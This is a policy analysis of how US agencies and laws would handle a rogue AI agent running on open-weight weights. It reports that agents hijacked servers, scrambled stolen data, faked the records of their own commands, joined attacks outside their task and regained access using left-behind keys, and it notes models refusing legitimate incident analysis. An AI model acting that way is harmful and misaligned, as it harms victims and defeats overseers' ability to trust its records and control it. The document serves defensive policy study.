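Responders can sometimes replace a developer's logs with records the agents leave behind. Hugging Face recovered many of the agents' records from an outside machine the agents had hijacked and used as a base. A simple search turned up only a quarter of the stolen secrets because the agents had scrambled much of their data. The investigators found the rest after working out the scrambling method.

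A seized server could hold even more if the agent runs on an open-weight model. Agent software normally keeps a running transcript, because the model needs to see what it has already done. A closed model's developer may hold the only copy of its reasoning, but when an agent runs public weights on a rented server, its reasoning, instructions and notes may all be on the same disk.

However, the agent can also reach that disk. At least 20% of the agents in the METR and Redwood transcripts showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained commands that an agent had successfully faked. These were small tests, and the agents were trying to fool the grader rather than human investigators. OpenAI's record was still mostly reliable because OpenAI kept it outside the agents' reach. Records on a rogue agent's own server lack that protection,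 so responders would need to check them against the logs of victims and hosting providers.

Counting copies was hard even for OpenAI, which owned the systems it was searching. Six days after reporting that the research models were shut down, it found another version of one of them still running. Responders searching rented servers and hijacked routers will probably miss more copies.

Stopping every agent may not be enough either. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage, and used them to regain administrator access. In the invented case, the home devices hold passwords and scripts for the same purpose, so responders could shut down every copy of the model and still leave behind what the next agent would need. Without a developer, they could report only that nobody had seen the agent for some weeks.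 They would not know how long it can lie dormant, so they could not say how many weeks would be enough to conclude it was gone.

### Studying the model without permission

Responders have one large advantage when the weights are public. They can download the model, run it on a machine with no outside connection, and study it for as long as they like without needing anyone's permission.

Hugging Face's investigation gives a limited example. Its staff gave the attackers' commands to Claude models to analyse, but the models refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The staff then switched to Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2, which they ran on their own servers. It helped them do in hours what would usually have taken days, and the stolen passwords in the logs stayed on those servers.

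This shows that an open model is a useful tool for responders, partly because of the access rules on hosted models. The METR and Redwood investigators ran into similar blocks with GPT-5.6 Sol until OpenAI lifted them, and OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access under a programme for trusted defenders. If companies approved responders before an incident, hosted models could do much of this work. Hugging Face still recommends having a capable model ready on one's own servers, because this also keeps sensitive data in-house.

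Open weights also let responders study the attacker's own model, which they can't do with a hosted model. Wijk and colleagues could read what OpenAI's research model had done, but they couldn't put it in a new situation and watch what it did. With an open-weight model, any competent laboratory could set up a copy of a victim's network and see which flaws the model tries to exploit, whether decoys fool it, and what it does after losing a server. Several laboratories could do this at once, without a company deciding what they could study. The Decoder reports that METR wants deeper investigations of the most serious incidents, including into what drove the agents. With public weights, laboratories could start such investigations without waiting for a company to invite them.

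These tests would reveal much about what the model can do, but much less about what one particular agent will do next. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, models became over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task when OpenAI gave them the instructions and software it uses in its public products. Responders who tested the agent's weights with different instructions could therefore badly misjudge how the agent would behave.

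An agent's behaviour also depends on what it has read. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack on Hugging Face began, and more than 90% quickly joined in. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined because other agents were doing it and the results might help the group. A fresh copy of the same model, with no messages to read, might have behaved differently. A rogue agent that has been running for weeks will also have its own notes, which a downloaded copy of the model won't contain.

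Modified weights also make it harder for responders to test the right model. OpenAI points out that much of a model's behaviour comes from the later stages of training, which somebody making a derivative can redo. In the invented case, responders who downloaded the Chinese company's original would be testing a model that still had its safeguards. The derivative's maker posted it publicly, but responders would first have to work out which of many similar derivatives the agent was using.

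Capturing a server intact could solve all three problems, because the weights, instructions and notes are all files on it. If the hosting provider wipes the machine instead, it stops one copy but may destroy the best evidence about the others.

### Could the publisher help?

If responders establish that the agent runs on a model from Z.AI, or from Alibaba, which publishes the Qwen models, the company could answer questions about the model's training and tests and compare a captured, modified version with the original. If the agent also used the company's paid service, the company could close that account and hand over its logs.

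The developer's training records might help to explain the agent's behaviour. OpenAI searched its research model's training records and found that the model had increasingly learned to probe the systems around it, because doing so sometimes earned it a reward. An outside laboratory with the weights could measure that habit but would struggle to trace its cause. Knowing the cause would help the publisher to fix its next model but would do little to stop an agent already running.

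The publisher still could not find or stop copies running elsewhere. It might be able to tell responders only a little more about an unmodified model than a good laboratory could find out in a few days.

Politics might keep the publisher from offering even that. Schneier predicts that the July attack would have caused an international crisis if the model behind it had come from a Chinese company. If the model's weights were public, its origin would be poor evidence of Chinese involvement, since anyone could run it. Hugging Face itself was running a Chinese open-weight model to investigate the attack. But a company facing American accusations would still have good reason to say little. Quartz (2026) reports that the United States has been considering limits on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, so the publisher could also lose customers by admitting a weakness.

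American officials now have a possible route for a request to China. On 25 September 2026, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced that the two countries would set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred term for AI. China's State Council confirmed the agreement the next day, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

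An open-weight agent that attacks businesses across borders seems to fit the channel's purpose. Before the summit, the US government wanted a "notification mechanism" for warning the other side about serious incidents (Dominican Republic Post, *What's the US–China AI 'hotline' that Trump plans to pitch to Xi*, 2026). Chen reports for Reuters that it also wanted to discuss cooperating to monitor AI-directed cyberattacks. There is some interest on the Chinese side too. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, cites the OpenAI incident as a reason for the two governments to keep talking.

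But passing on a warning is easier than getting technical help from a private company. Each government published one sentence about the channel, and neither sentence names the offices at either end, defines an incident or sets a time for replying. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that, without agencies able to evaluate models and authorise action, support from national leaders "produces a channel rather than a process". A request about an agent would have to go from American responders to an American official, then to a Chinese official, then to the company, and back again. The agent could spread during that exchange, since Palisade's agent reached servers in four countries in less than three hours.

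Open weights are also a sensitive subject. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends keeping open-source policy out of the US–China talks and concentrating on shared technical risks such as cybersecurity. A request for help with one agent could fit within that limit if officials avoided arguing about whether the company should have released the model.

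The channel would probably be most useful for preventing a misunderstanding. American officials could tell Beijing that they were dealing with an agent built on a Chinese model and did not assume that China was behind it. If some of the servers were in China, the officials could ask for help shutting them down. For technical questions, writing directly to the publisher's security staff would be quicker, and responders could start testing the weights while they waited for a reply.

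## Which federal agency would act?

No public US law or directive appears to name an agency to lead the response to a rogue AI agent. The FBI would probably hunt the agent while CISA helped its victims, because a 2016 presidential directive gives them those jobs in any serious cyberattack. The directive leaves open who would study the agent's model and who would notice that a string of small break-ins was the work of one agent.

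### The 2016 directive

The White House's *United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), better known as Presidential Policy Directive 41 or PPD-41, divides the federal response to a cyber incident into three jobs that agencies do at the same time. For a significant incident, each job has a lead:

- Threat response means investigating, collecting evidence, attributing the attack, linking related incidents and disrupting the attacker. The Justice Department leads, acting through the FBI and a joint task force of investigators.
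- Asset response means helping victims protect and repair their systems, and finding others with the same weaknesses. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) leads, these days through CISA.
- Intelligence support means building a shared picture of the threat and working out what nobody knows yet. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads.

Under the directive, a cyber incident is any event on or through a computer network that endangers computers, the things they control or the information on them, regardless of who or what causes it. The directive's opening paragraph lists malfunction and human error among the dangers to networks, so an attack that no person ordered would count as a cyber incident.

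The size requirement is harder to meet. The lead roles apply only to significant incidents, those likely to do demonstrable harm to national security, the economy, public confidence or similar interests. Agencies handle all other incidents under their ordinary policies. If an agent stole a few thousand dollars from each of fifty businesses, each theft might be too small to qualify on its own. Related incidents can qualify as a group, but someone first has to work out that they are related.

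The leads meet in a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. Senior White House committees can set one up, and so can any two agencies that regularly attend the government's Cyber Response Group, a committee that supports the National Security Council (NSC). The coordination group can bring in other agencies, companies and foreign governments, but it gives nobody new powers. Each agency keeps command of its own people and equipment, so the FBI and CISA can't give each other orders. Disputes go to the Cyber Response Group and then to the NSC.

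Agencies formed such a group in December 2020, after a private security firm found malicious code that Russian intelligence officers had hidden in network software made by SolarWinds. CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to disconnect the software at once, but could only advise SolarWinds' thousands of private customers to do the same. The government took about three weeks to say publicly that the attackers were probably Russian, and another three months to name the intelligence service responsible. The arrangements worked, but attribution was slow even though the adversary was familiar.

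### How much of this is still in place

PPD-41 still seems to be in force, although a president can replace such a directive without asking Congress or telling the public. The National Cyber Incident Response Plan, which sets out the roles of agencies, states and companies, also dates from 2016. In December 2024 CISA published a draft replacement, the *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), with a notice that it did not represent the government's final position. The comment period has since closed, and CISA has apparently not issued a final version. Officials facing a rogue agent in late 2026 would therefore probably be working from a ten-year-old plan.

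Several of the offices named in PPD-41 have since changed. In 2018 the White House abolished the post of Cybersecurity Coordinator, who chaired the Cyber Response Group, though the directive allows for "an equivalent successor". The DHS centre assigned to lead asset response is now part of CISA. In August 2025 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence announced that it would cut its staff by more than 40% and move the core work of its cyber threat centre, the named lead for intelligence support, into other units.

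Staff cuts probably matter more than the new names. CISA lost about a third of its workforce in 2025, and the NSC made deep cuts that May. Unless they have rehired since, they now divide the work the same way with far fewer people. An agent that attacked hundreds of small businesses at once would strain CISA in particular, since helping each victim takes a lot of staff time.

### What each body can do

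| Body | What it can do itself | What it can only advise on or coordinate | Relevant expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | Investigate, obtain warrants and court orders, seize servers | Repairs to victims' systems | Tracing hackers and taking down botnets |
| CISA | Give orders to federal civilian agencies, help victims who accept help | Security at private companies, including hosting providers | Network defence and software flaws |
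| CAISI | Test AI models | Any action against an agent | Evaluating models |
| Intelligence director's office | Combine and assess intelligence | Investigations and disruption | Foreign governments and their hackers |
| National Cyber Director | Lead planning and coordinate cyber policy | Other agencies' operations | Cyber policy |
| NSC | Put options to the president and settle disputes between agencies | Day-to-day operations | National security policy |
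| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinate AI policy, collect reports from AI companies | Any action against an agent | AI policy, with access to the companies |

The FBI has most of the legal powers in this table. It can ask a court for a hosting provider's customer records or for permission to seize the server, and its agents in embassies can ask foreign police to do the same. It can open a case when somebody reports a break-in. Whether computer-crime law applies to an autonomous system is an open question.

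CISA can order only federal civilian agencies to patch or disconnect vulnerable systems. It uses emergency directives, which DHS issues under federal information-security law, to make them act within days. The directives also cover systems that contractors run for those agencies. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are responsible for their own systems, and CISA can't order a bank, a hospital or a hosting provider to disconnect anything. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) describes a bill that would let DHS order AI companies to shut down dangerous models.

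CISA can also subpoena an internet provider to find out who owns a vulnerable device connected to critical infrastructure, so that it can warn the owner. Congress excluded home computers and household routers from this power. If an agent hid on those devices, CISA would have to rely on internet providers to pass on warnings voluntarily.

CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has the most relevant technical skill but almost no power. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It needs a company's agreement to test an unreleased model, but it can test an open-weight model without anyone's permission. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and responders would want similar work done on a captured derivative. PPD-41 predates CAISI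 and gives it no role, though a coordination group could invite it to take part if someone thought to do so.

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, published in November 2025 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends funding CAISI properly and giving it a much larger role as the lead across government for AI risks. That would give officials an obvious place to take questions about a model. It would not by itself give CAISI warrants, investigators or any authority over the FBI, so responding to a rogue agent would still require both agencies.

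The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Pentagon, has its own AI security centre and extensive experience of breaking into computers. The law is also unsettled on how far military cyber forces may act against machines inside the United States.

The National Cyber Director and the NSC would both have a role in coordinating the response. Congress created the director's post in 2021 to advise the president and lead planning for the government's response to major cyberattacks. The same law bars the director from directing criminal investigations or disruption operations. The director can therefore write the plan for a rogue agent beforehand and press agencies to follow it, but can't order a server seized. PPD-41, which predates the post, routes decisions through the NSC, so in practice the two offices would have to agree on who chairs which meetings.

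None of these bodies employs many people who understand how frontier models behave. CNAS found that this expertise was concentrated in a handful of companies and that the government was "playing catch-up". A presidential memo of June 2026 tries to address this by calling on the FBI, the intelligence director's office and the National Cyber Director's office to keep up "deep, proactive" partnerships with the AI industry, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. American companies could be useful even when the rogue agent runs on another developer's model, because their researchers know how to analyse one. But their help would be voluntary, and during a large attack they might be busy protecting their own systems.

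### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October 2026, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other leaders as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and the White House chief of staff.

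The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. At its first meeting, it commissioned a report on AI risks, including "model control and accountability", but discussed no new laws or rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the voluntary accord that AI companies signed in September. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official, is building a system for the companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks and similar problems.

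On 3 December the task force and the companies set deadlines for four goals of the accord. One deadline gives the companies until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

So far, nearly all of the task force's work has concerned companies that run their own models. Stan describes its first case as an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, so there was a known company to hold responsible. The task force's leaders have warned companies that they will not tolerate "delayed notification" or "a failure to take responsibility", but they cannot warn someone they cannot identify who has abandoned an agent on a rented server. Public accounts of the task force mention no power to investigate, seize equipment or shut anything down.

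Even so, Clayton's position could be useful. The intelligence director already leads intelligence support under PPD-41 and now also has a direct line to the president on AI, so he could quickly warn the president that an attack might have no human behind it. But none of the task force's four leaders comes from the Justice Department or DHS, which lead the other two jobs under PPD-41. And because the task force answers to the chief of staff while the Cyber Response Group answers to the NSC, two sets of officials could each believe they were coordinating the response to a fast-moving incident.

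Its members may also disagree with each other. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) says the group's task is to "reconcile fiercely divided Cabinet factions". Disputes about AI policy can wait for a meeting, but members would have to decide whether to treat an attack as Chinese while it was still under way.

### Recognising a rogue agent

The first signs of a rogue agent would look like ordinary crime. One company finds that its cloud account has been used to rent servers, another finds a stolen password in use, and a hosting provider gets a chargeback from a bank. Each might call a different police force or FBI office, or only its insurer.

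Investigators can no longer tell much about who is in charge of an intrusion from its speed, which used to be a clue that software was doing the work. People used AI agents in sharply more attacks during autumn 2026, so an investigator who assumed that a person was behind an automated-looking intrusion would nearly always be right.

Many victims won't tell the federal government what happened. A 2022 law will require critical infrastructure companies to report serious cyber incidents to CISA, but its rules were still pending in late September 2026, with key details uncertain (Poireault, 2026, *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*). Even the finished rules will not cover every business that an agent might rob.

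CISA has improved how it handles the reports it gets. *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes changes that cut duplicate questions and help analysts decide which reports to read first. In the same month, according to *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026), CISA gave its staff guidance on what senior officials need to know about major risks and the agency's ability to respond. Both should help analysts connect scattered incidents and alert senior officials to the links. Connecting incidents is harder when the agent varies its methods, as the experimental worm did.

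Even after seizing a server, investigators might never learn whether anyone is still giving the agent orders. A transcript showing weeks of activity with no new instructions would be good evidence that nobody was directing it, but someone could still be steering it through messages on public websites or waiting to see what it stole.

Foreign governments complicate this further. A state caught hacking could claim that its agent had gone rogue, and investigators would find that hard to disprove. Investigators could just as easily wrongly blame the Chinese government for a rogue agent only because it ran on a Chinese model.

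The government's definitions depend on the same missing facts. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance published in October, distinguishes a cybersecurity incident from a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that get around its operator's limits. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to act that way. An agent's break-ins might count as instructed if the unknown person who started it told it to make money by any means, but the same break-ins would be a control incident if that person told it to tidy up some files.

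The FBI and CISA can start work before deciding whether a break-in was carried out by a criminal or a rogue agent, because it is a cyber incident either way. But they might start with the wrong methods. Investigators looking for a criminal sometimes leave a server running to see who logs in. If an agent is making a new copy every few hours, waiting could leave them with many more servers to find, and nobody might ever log in.

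### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports on an exercise that tested how senior officials might handle that uncertainty. The research organisation RAND began running the two-hour exercise, called Robot Insurgency, in spring 2025 and completed four runs over two months. It allows for 10 to 16 participants, who play members of the NSC's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the national security adviser.

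The exercise has two turns. In the first, a massive cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, similar attacks are hitting other countries, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second, set a week later, officials know that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, are spreading through computer systems worldwide, and have begun to take over factories, but nobody knows the agents' goals.

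In all four runs the participants' advice depended on whom they suspected:

| Suspected attacker | What participants wanted to do |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt China elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it |
| A rogue AI agent | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the spread |

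The United States can't easily mobilise against China while urgently asking for its help. Participants therefore looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They chose to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and prepare to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

They also found they lacked a way to analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly, trace its owner, and tell an accident from a deliberate attack. They didn't know which systems the government could shut down selectively, or how it would get the owners to cooperate. In the second turn, every group wanted to attack the agents but none knew how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They asked for backup systems, rules of engagement, plans for working with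 other countries and a private channel to China. One group pointed out that the agents might have compromised the telephone and internet links that officials would use to organise a response.

The finding about attribution is convincing because it follows from the choices themselves and came up in every run. The finding that the government lacked a plan deserves more caution. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Smith and colleagues list invitations to the Departments of War, State, Treasury and Commerce and to the intelligence agencies, but not to Justice, which leads threat response, or Homeland Security, which leads asset response. People from the FBI or CISA might have known of plans that the others didn't, or confirmed that there weren't any.

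The exercise also didn't test the hardest part of a less visible case, which is working out what is happening. Its attack killed 26 people on the first day, so it got the cabinet's attention without anyone having to link fraud reports. Participants learned what was behind the attack after a week because that was in the script, but real officials might still be arguing about it after a month.

### Are the existing arrangements enough?

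There is a good case for keeping the current arrangements. PPD-41 covers an agent whatever its motives, and the agencies have practice forming a coordination group and responding to attackers they can't name. Attacks with nobody in charge are not entirely new either, since computer worms have kept spreading for years after their creators lost interest. A special agency for rogue AI would still need the FBI's warrants and CISA's contacts with victims, and it would have to spend the first hours of a crisis arranging to use them.

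The case against is that threat response usually results in arrests, indictments, sanctions and diplomatic pressure, none of which affects an agent that nobody directs. PPD-41 gives the Justice Department the lead because significant incidents will often involve a possible "nation-state actor" or some other link to national security. The assignment still holds if no state is involved, but the people carrying it out have spent their careers looking for human adversaries. If they conclude that no human is giving the orders, they may also treat the case as less urgent because there is nobody to catch. CISA would still help victims, but the agent would keep finding new ones.

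Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) had already described much of this problem in *AI Emergency Preparedness*. They looked for gaps in how the government would detect, escalate and respond to three imagined emergencies (a model that escapes its developer, a foreign state that steals a model's weights, and a published model that helps people make biological weapons). Escalation could fail because a junior official who heard an alarming report might not know whom to tell, or might tell a superior who didn't see why it was alarming. They recommended training the staff of at least one government hotline to recognise AI emergencies, running regular drills, setting up an emergency office, and specifying what each agency is and isn't supposed to do.

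They offered little for dealing with weights that were already public. They set out a response to the loss-of-control emergency, starting with the first 48 hours, when the government would halt development and secure the weights. They wrote about preventing the theft and publication of weights instead of responding to them, because weights cannot be "unreleased". None of their three emergencies involves an undirected agent running on a downloaded model.

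Some of the gaps have narrowed since 2024. The NIST, NSA and CISA guidance recommends drills and severity scores for incidents, and Michael's reporting system should give AI companies a clear place to send warnings. The United States and China have agreed on paper to a channel for AI incidents, which RAND's participants had asked for. The Super Intelligence Force partly meets the call for an emergency office, though its first product is a report, not a response plan. But in January 2025 Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order, which had required developers to report safety tests to the government. Nearly all these changes concern what developers do. Wasil and colleagues' request for clearer responsibilities remains largely unmet for an agent that has no developer.

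On balance, the government already has suitable lead agencies for investigating an agent and helping its victims, and replacing them would be a mistake. But nobody is responsible for asking whether a group of intrusions might have no human behind it, no rule brings in CAISI to examine the model when that seems possible, and nobody has decided in advance when stopping the agent's copies should take priority over finding a culprit. A president could fix these smaller gaps by amending PPD-41, without a new law or agency.

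### Who would act in the invented case

In the invented case, the security staff who first notice the agent would probably report a burglary to the nearest FBI office, and other victims would do the same elsewhere or tell nobody. The FBI could have several small fraud and hacking cases open for some time before realizing they were one case. No one would be required to call CAISI. Investigators would probably link the cases when they seized a server at one of the two US hosts and found the modified Chinese model on it, which could also start an argument about Beijing. If the agencies then judged the incidents significant when taken together, the FBI would lead the search for the remaining servers and ask police abroad about the foreign host. CISA would warn businesses and publish signs of infection, but it could not order either US host to act or make anyone unplug a hijacked router. Clayton's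 office would try to establish whether a state was involved, and the Super Intelligence Force might brief the president. If investigators never found the person who started the agent, the FBI would have an open criminal case with no suspect and would have to decide how long to keep looking for copies.

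## How far do current laws and plans depend on a developer?

Nearly all current laws and plans depend on a developer. The AI bills before Congress, the state laws on frontier AI (the most capable models) and the main published plan for a loss of control place most duties on a company that trained a model or sells access to it. In the hypothetical case, no such company controls the agent, so most of these duties would fall on nobody, or on people who can't be found.

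### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026 U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). The bill would require large AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that none of the American ones lets officials halt a running AI system.

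The bill applies to a company that operates a covered AI system, or a larger system that includes one, and offers that system to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. A system is covered only if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* also describes both thresholds as requirements. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

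None of these conditions requires the company to have trained the model. The bill's wording applies to anyone who runs a large enough model and sells access to it, although its sponsors and the press describe it as a bill about developers.

A covered company would have to be able to stop the model producing output, end users' access, suspend a risky account or pattern of use, and shut the whole system down. It would also have to report a "covered incident" to DHS within 15 days of learning about it. DHS, acting through CISA, would write the detailed rules within 90 days of the bill becoming law and would also consider milder measures, such as slowing a model down or disabling one of its abilities.

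Four kinds of event count as covered incidents, provided they happen outside structured testing:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides an ability, intention or action from monitoring or from a shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

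If the Secretary, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, finds that such an incident has occurred, DHS can order "the covered entity at issue" to act. The company must then preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn users where it can, and confirm that it has carried out the order. It can ask DHS to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order stays in force meanwhile. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

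### Who could receive a shutdown order?

An agent that breaks into businesses on its own initiative could easily meet the last trigger on that list, but finding a company to receive the order would be difficult.

| Party in the invented case | Would the bill cover it? | What could an order stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese publisher | Only if it also sells access to the model and earns $500 million a year from it | Its own hosted service |
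| Author of the derivative | No, unless they run a service of that size | Nothing |
| Person who started the agent | No, because they offer the model to nobody | Nothing |
| Hosting providers | Not for renting out servers, though possibly for selling access to a model | The provider's own model service |
| Owners of hijacked devices | No | Nothing |

A download page probably isn't a "similar mechanism" to a hosted service, since an interface and a hosted service both keep the model on the company's own machines. Even if it were, a publisher that only releases files would fail the first condition because it doesn't operate the model for anyone.

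A publisher that does qualify because of its paid service would have to be able to shut down "such technology". If that phrase included downloaded copies, no publisher could comply, and the bill would effectively ban large companies from releasing weights. DHS and the courts would more likely apply it only to the publisher's own servers. DHS could then order the Chinese company to close its paid service, which would cut off its customers without affecting the agent.

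CISA could try to fix this through its rules. It would have to update the definitions every year and consider, among other things, how companies make model weights available. This might let it add publishers to the list, but no rule could give a publisher control over copies it has already released.

The bill could still help by letting DHS subpoena documents and testimony for the bill's purposes, a power the text doesn't expressly limit to covered companies. After a covered incident, CISA might therefore be able to demand a hosting provider's records, though a court could read the power more narrowly. The FBI can already obtain such records through the courts, so the gain would be modest.

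### Lieu's case for starting with closed models

Rep. Ted Lieu accepted in an August interview with CNBC that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models (reproduced in Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). He called them "a difficult problem" because a company can't fix a model once people have downloaded and changed it. He left open including them in an alert system later.

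Lieu's case for acting now rests on incidents with closed models. He told CNBC that these models were already breaking into other companies' systems, and *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026) cites cases that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed. He also points to 12 June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone until the department relented. Lieu argues that the government had to improvise with a trade rule because it had no proper procedure for AI emergencies.

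That is a fair argument for the bill, but the June order worked only because Anthropic could withdraw its models. If the company had published the weights, the order would not have stopped copies that people had already downloaded.

The bill does not clearly cover even the incident its sponsors cite most. Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out that the posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack. OpenAI's agents were taking part in a structured test, which the bill excludes, and most of them ran on a model that OpenAI had not offered to anyone. DHS could argue that it was no longer a test once the agents reached someone else's servers. Congress could settle this by changing a few words, but it could not solve the problem of open weights that way.

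In early December 2026 the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on 18 November, wants Congress to pass the bill before its term ends in early January. If Congress doesn't, the bill's sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Two bills about reporting and emergency orders

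A second Moran bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would have the Commerce Department decide which models pose significant risks. Their developers would have seven days to report dangerous behaviour or abilities. The bill has no revenue threshold, so the department could designate a Chinese publisher. It could also designate someone who substantially modifies a model, if the changes push the model over one of the department's thresholds. Removing a model's safeguards might well do that.

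On paper, the pseudonymous author of a derivative could have a legal duty to report an incident, with fines of up to $2 million a day for failing to, but nobody would know whom to fine. The publisher can be found, but its seven days to report begin only when it knows or reasonably believes that an incident has happened. It cannot see what downloaded copies are doing, so it would probably hear about a rogue agent from the news or from American officials.

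The part about abilities is more useful. A publisher tests its own model, and if it found that the model could greatly speed up hacking, for instance, it would have to report this even if no one had misused the model. Officials might then know what the model could do before an agent appeared. A foreign publisher's report would help too, if it complied, because reporting doesn't require control over any copies.

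The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, deals with open weights more directly. Its basic duties apply to any company that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Making a model available for others to copy or modify counts as deploying it, so a publisher would have to issue a report on the model's uses, restrictions and any formal risk assessments by the time it released the weights. It would also have to report a loss of control within 72 hours of learning enough to believe that one had occurred.

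The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders under this bill only if there were an imminent risk that a model would contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An order could suspend or restrict a developer's work on the model, its release or its internal use. By default the order would also apply to modified versions, including retrained, compressed and merged ones.

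An order against the Chinese model would therefore cover the derivative in the invented case. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts in concert with them. Neither the derivative's author nor a hosting provider that has rented a server to someone using a false name has any connection with the developer, so the order would not bind anyone running the derivative.

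An order against the publisher might still slow the model's distribution. If an American model-sharing site kept offering the publisher's official files after receiving the order, the government could argue that the site was acting in concert with the publisher. Taking those files down would make the model harder to find but wouldn't affect an agent that already had a copy.

The FRONTIER Act could also hinder the government's response, though the risk is small. It would make these emergency orders the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier developer's release of a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Seizing a server to stop one agent probably falls outside that rule, since it targets one copy rather than the model's release. But if the government told every American host to remove a model, the model's publisher would have a stronger argument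 that officials had used the wrong procedure.

According to LegiScan's pages on the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) and the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), both bills are before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and the FRONTIER Act is also before the Science Committee.

Neither bill requires hosting providers or victims to report anything. The FRONTIER Act would let members of the public report incidents confidentially. House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* summarises a proposal for NIST to collect voluntary reports of AI flaws and failures. A victim could use such a channel if it knew the channel existed and realised that an AI, rather than an ordinary hacker, had robbed it.

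### State laws and an earlier warning from California

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. These laws may not last in their present form. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names all three as targets of the FRONTIER Act's ban on new state duties for developers. However, Broadband Breakfast reports that Trahan published a revised outline in November that would preserve state laws that are stronger than the federal one.

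As Perez notes, neither the California law nor the New York law gives anyone authority to interrupt a model after an incident. Both laws require developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but an agent running on downloaded weights has no developer controls to get around. Other kinds of reportable incident could involve it, but the duty to report them would still fall on the developer. In the invented case, nobody with first-hand knowledge of the agent would have to report it.

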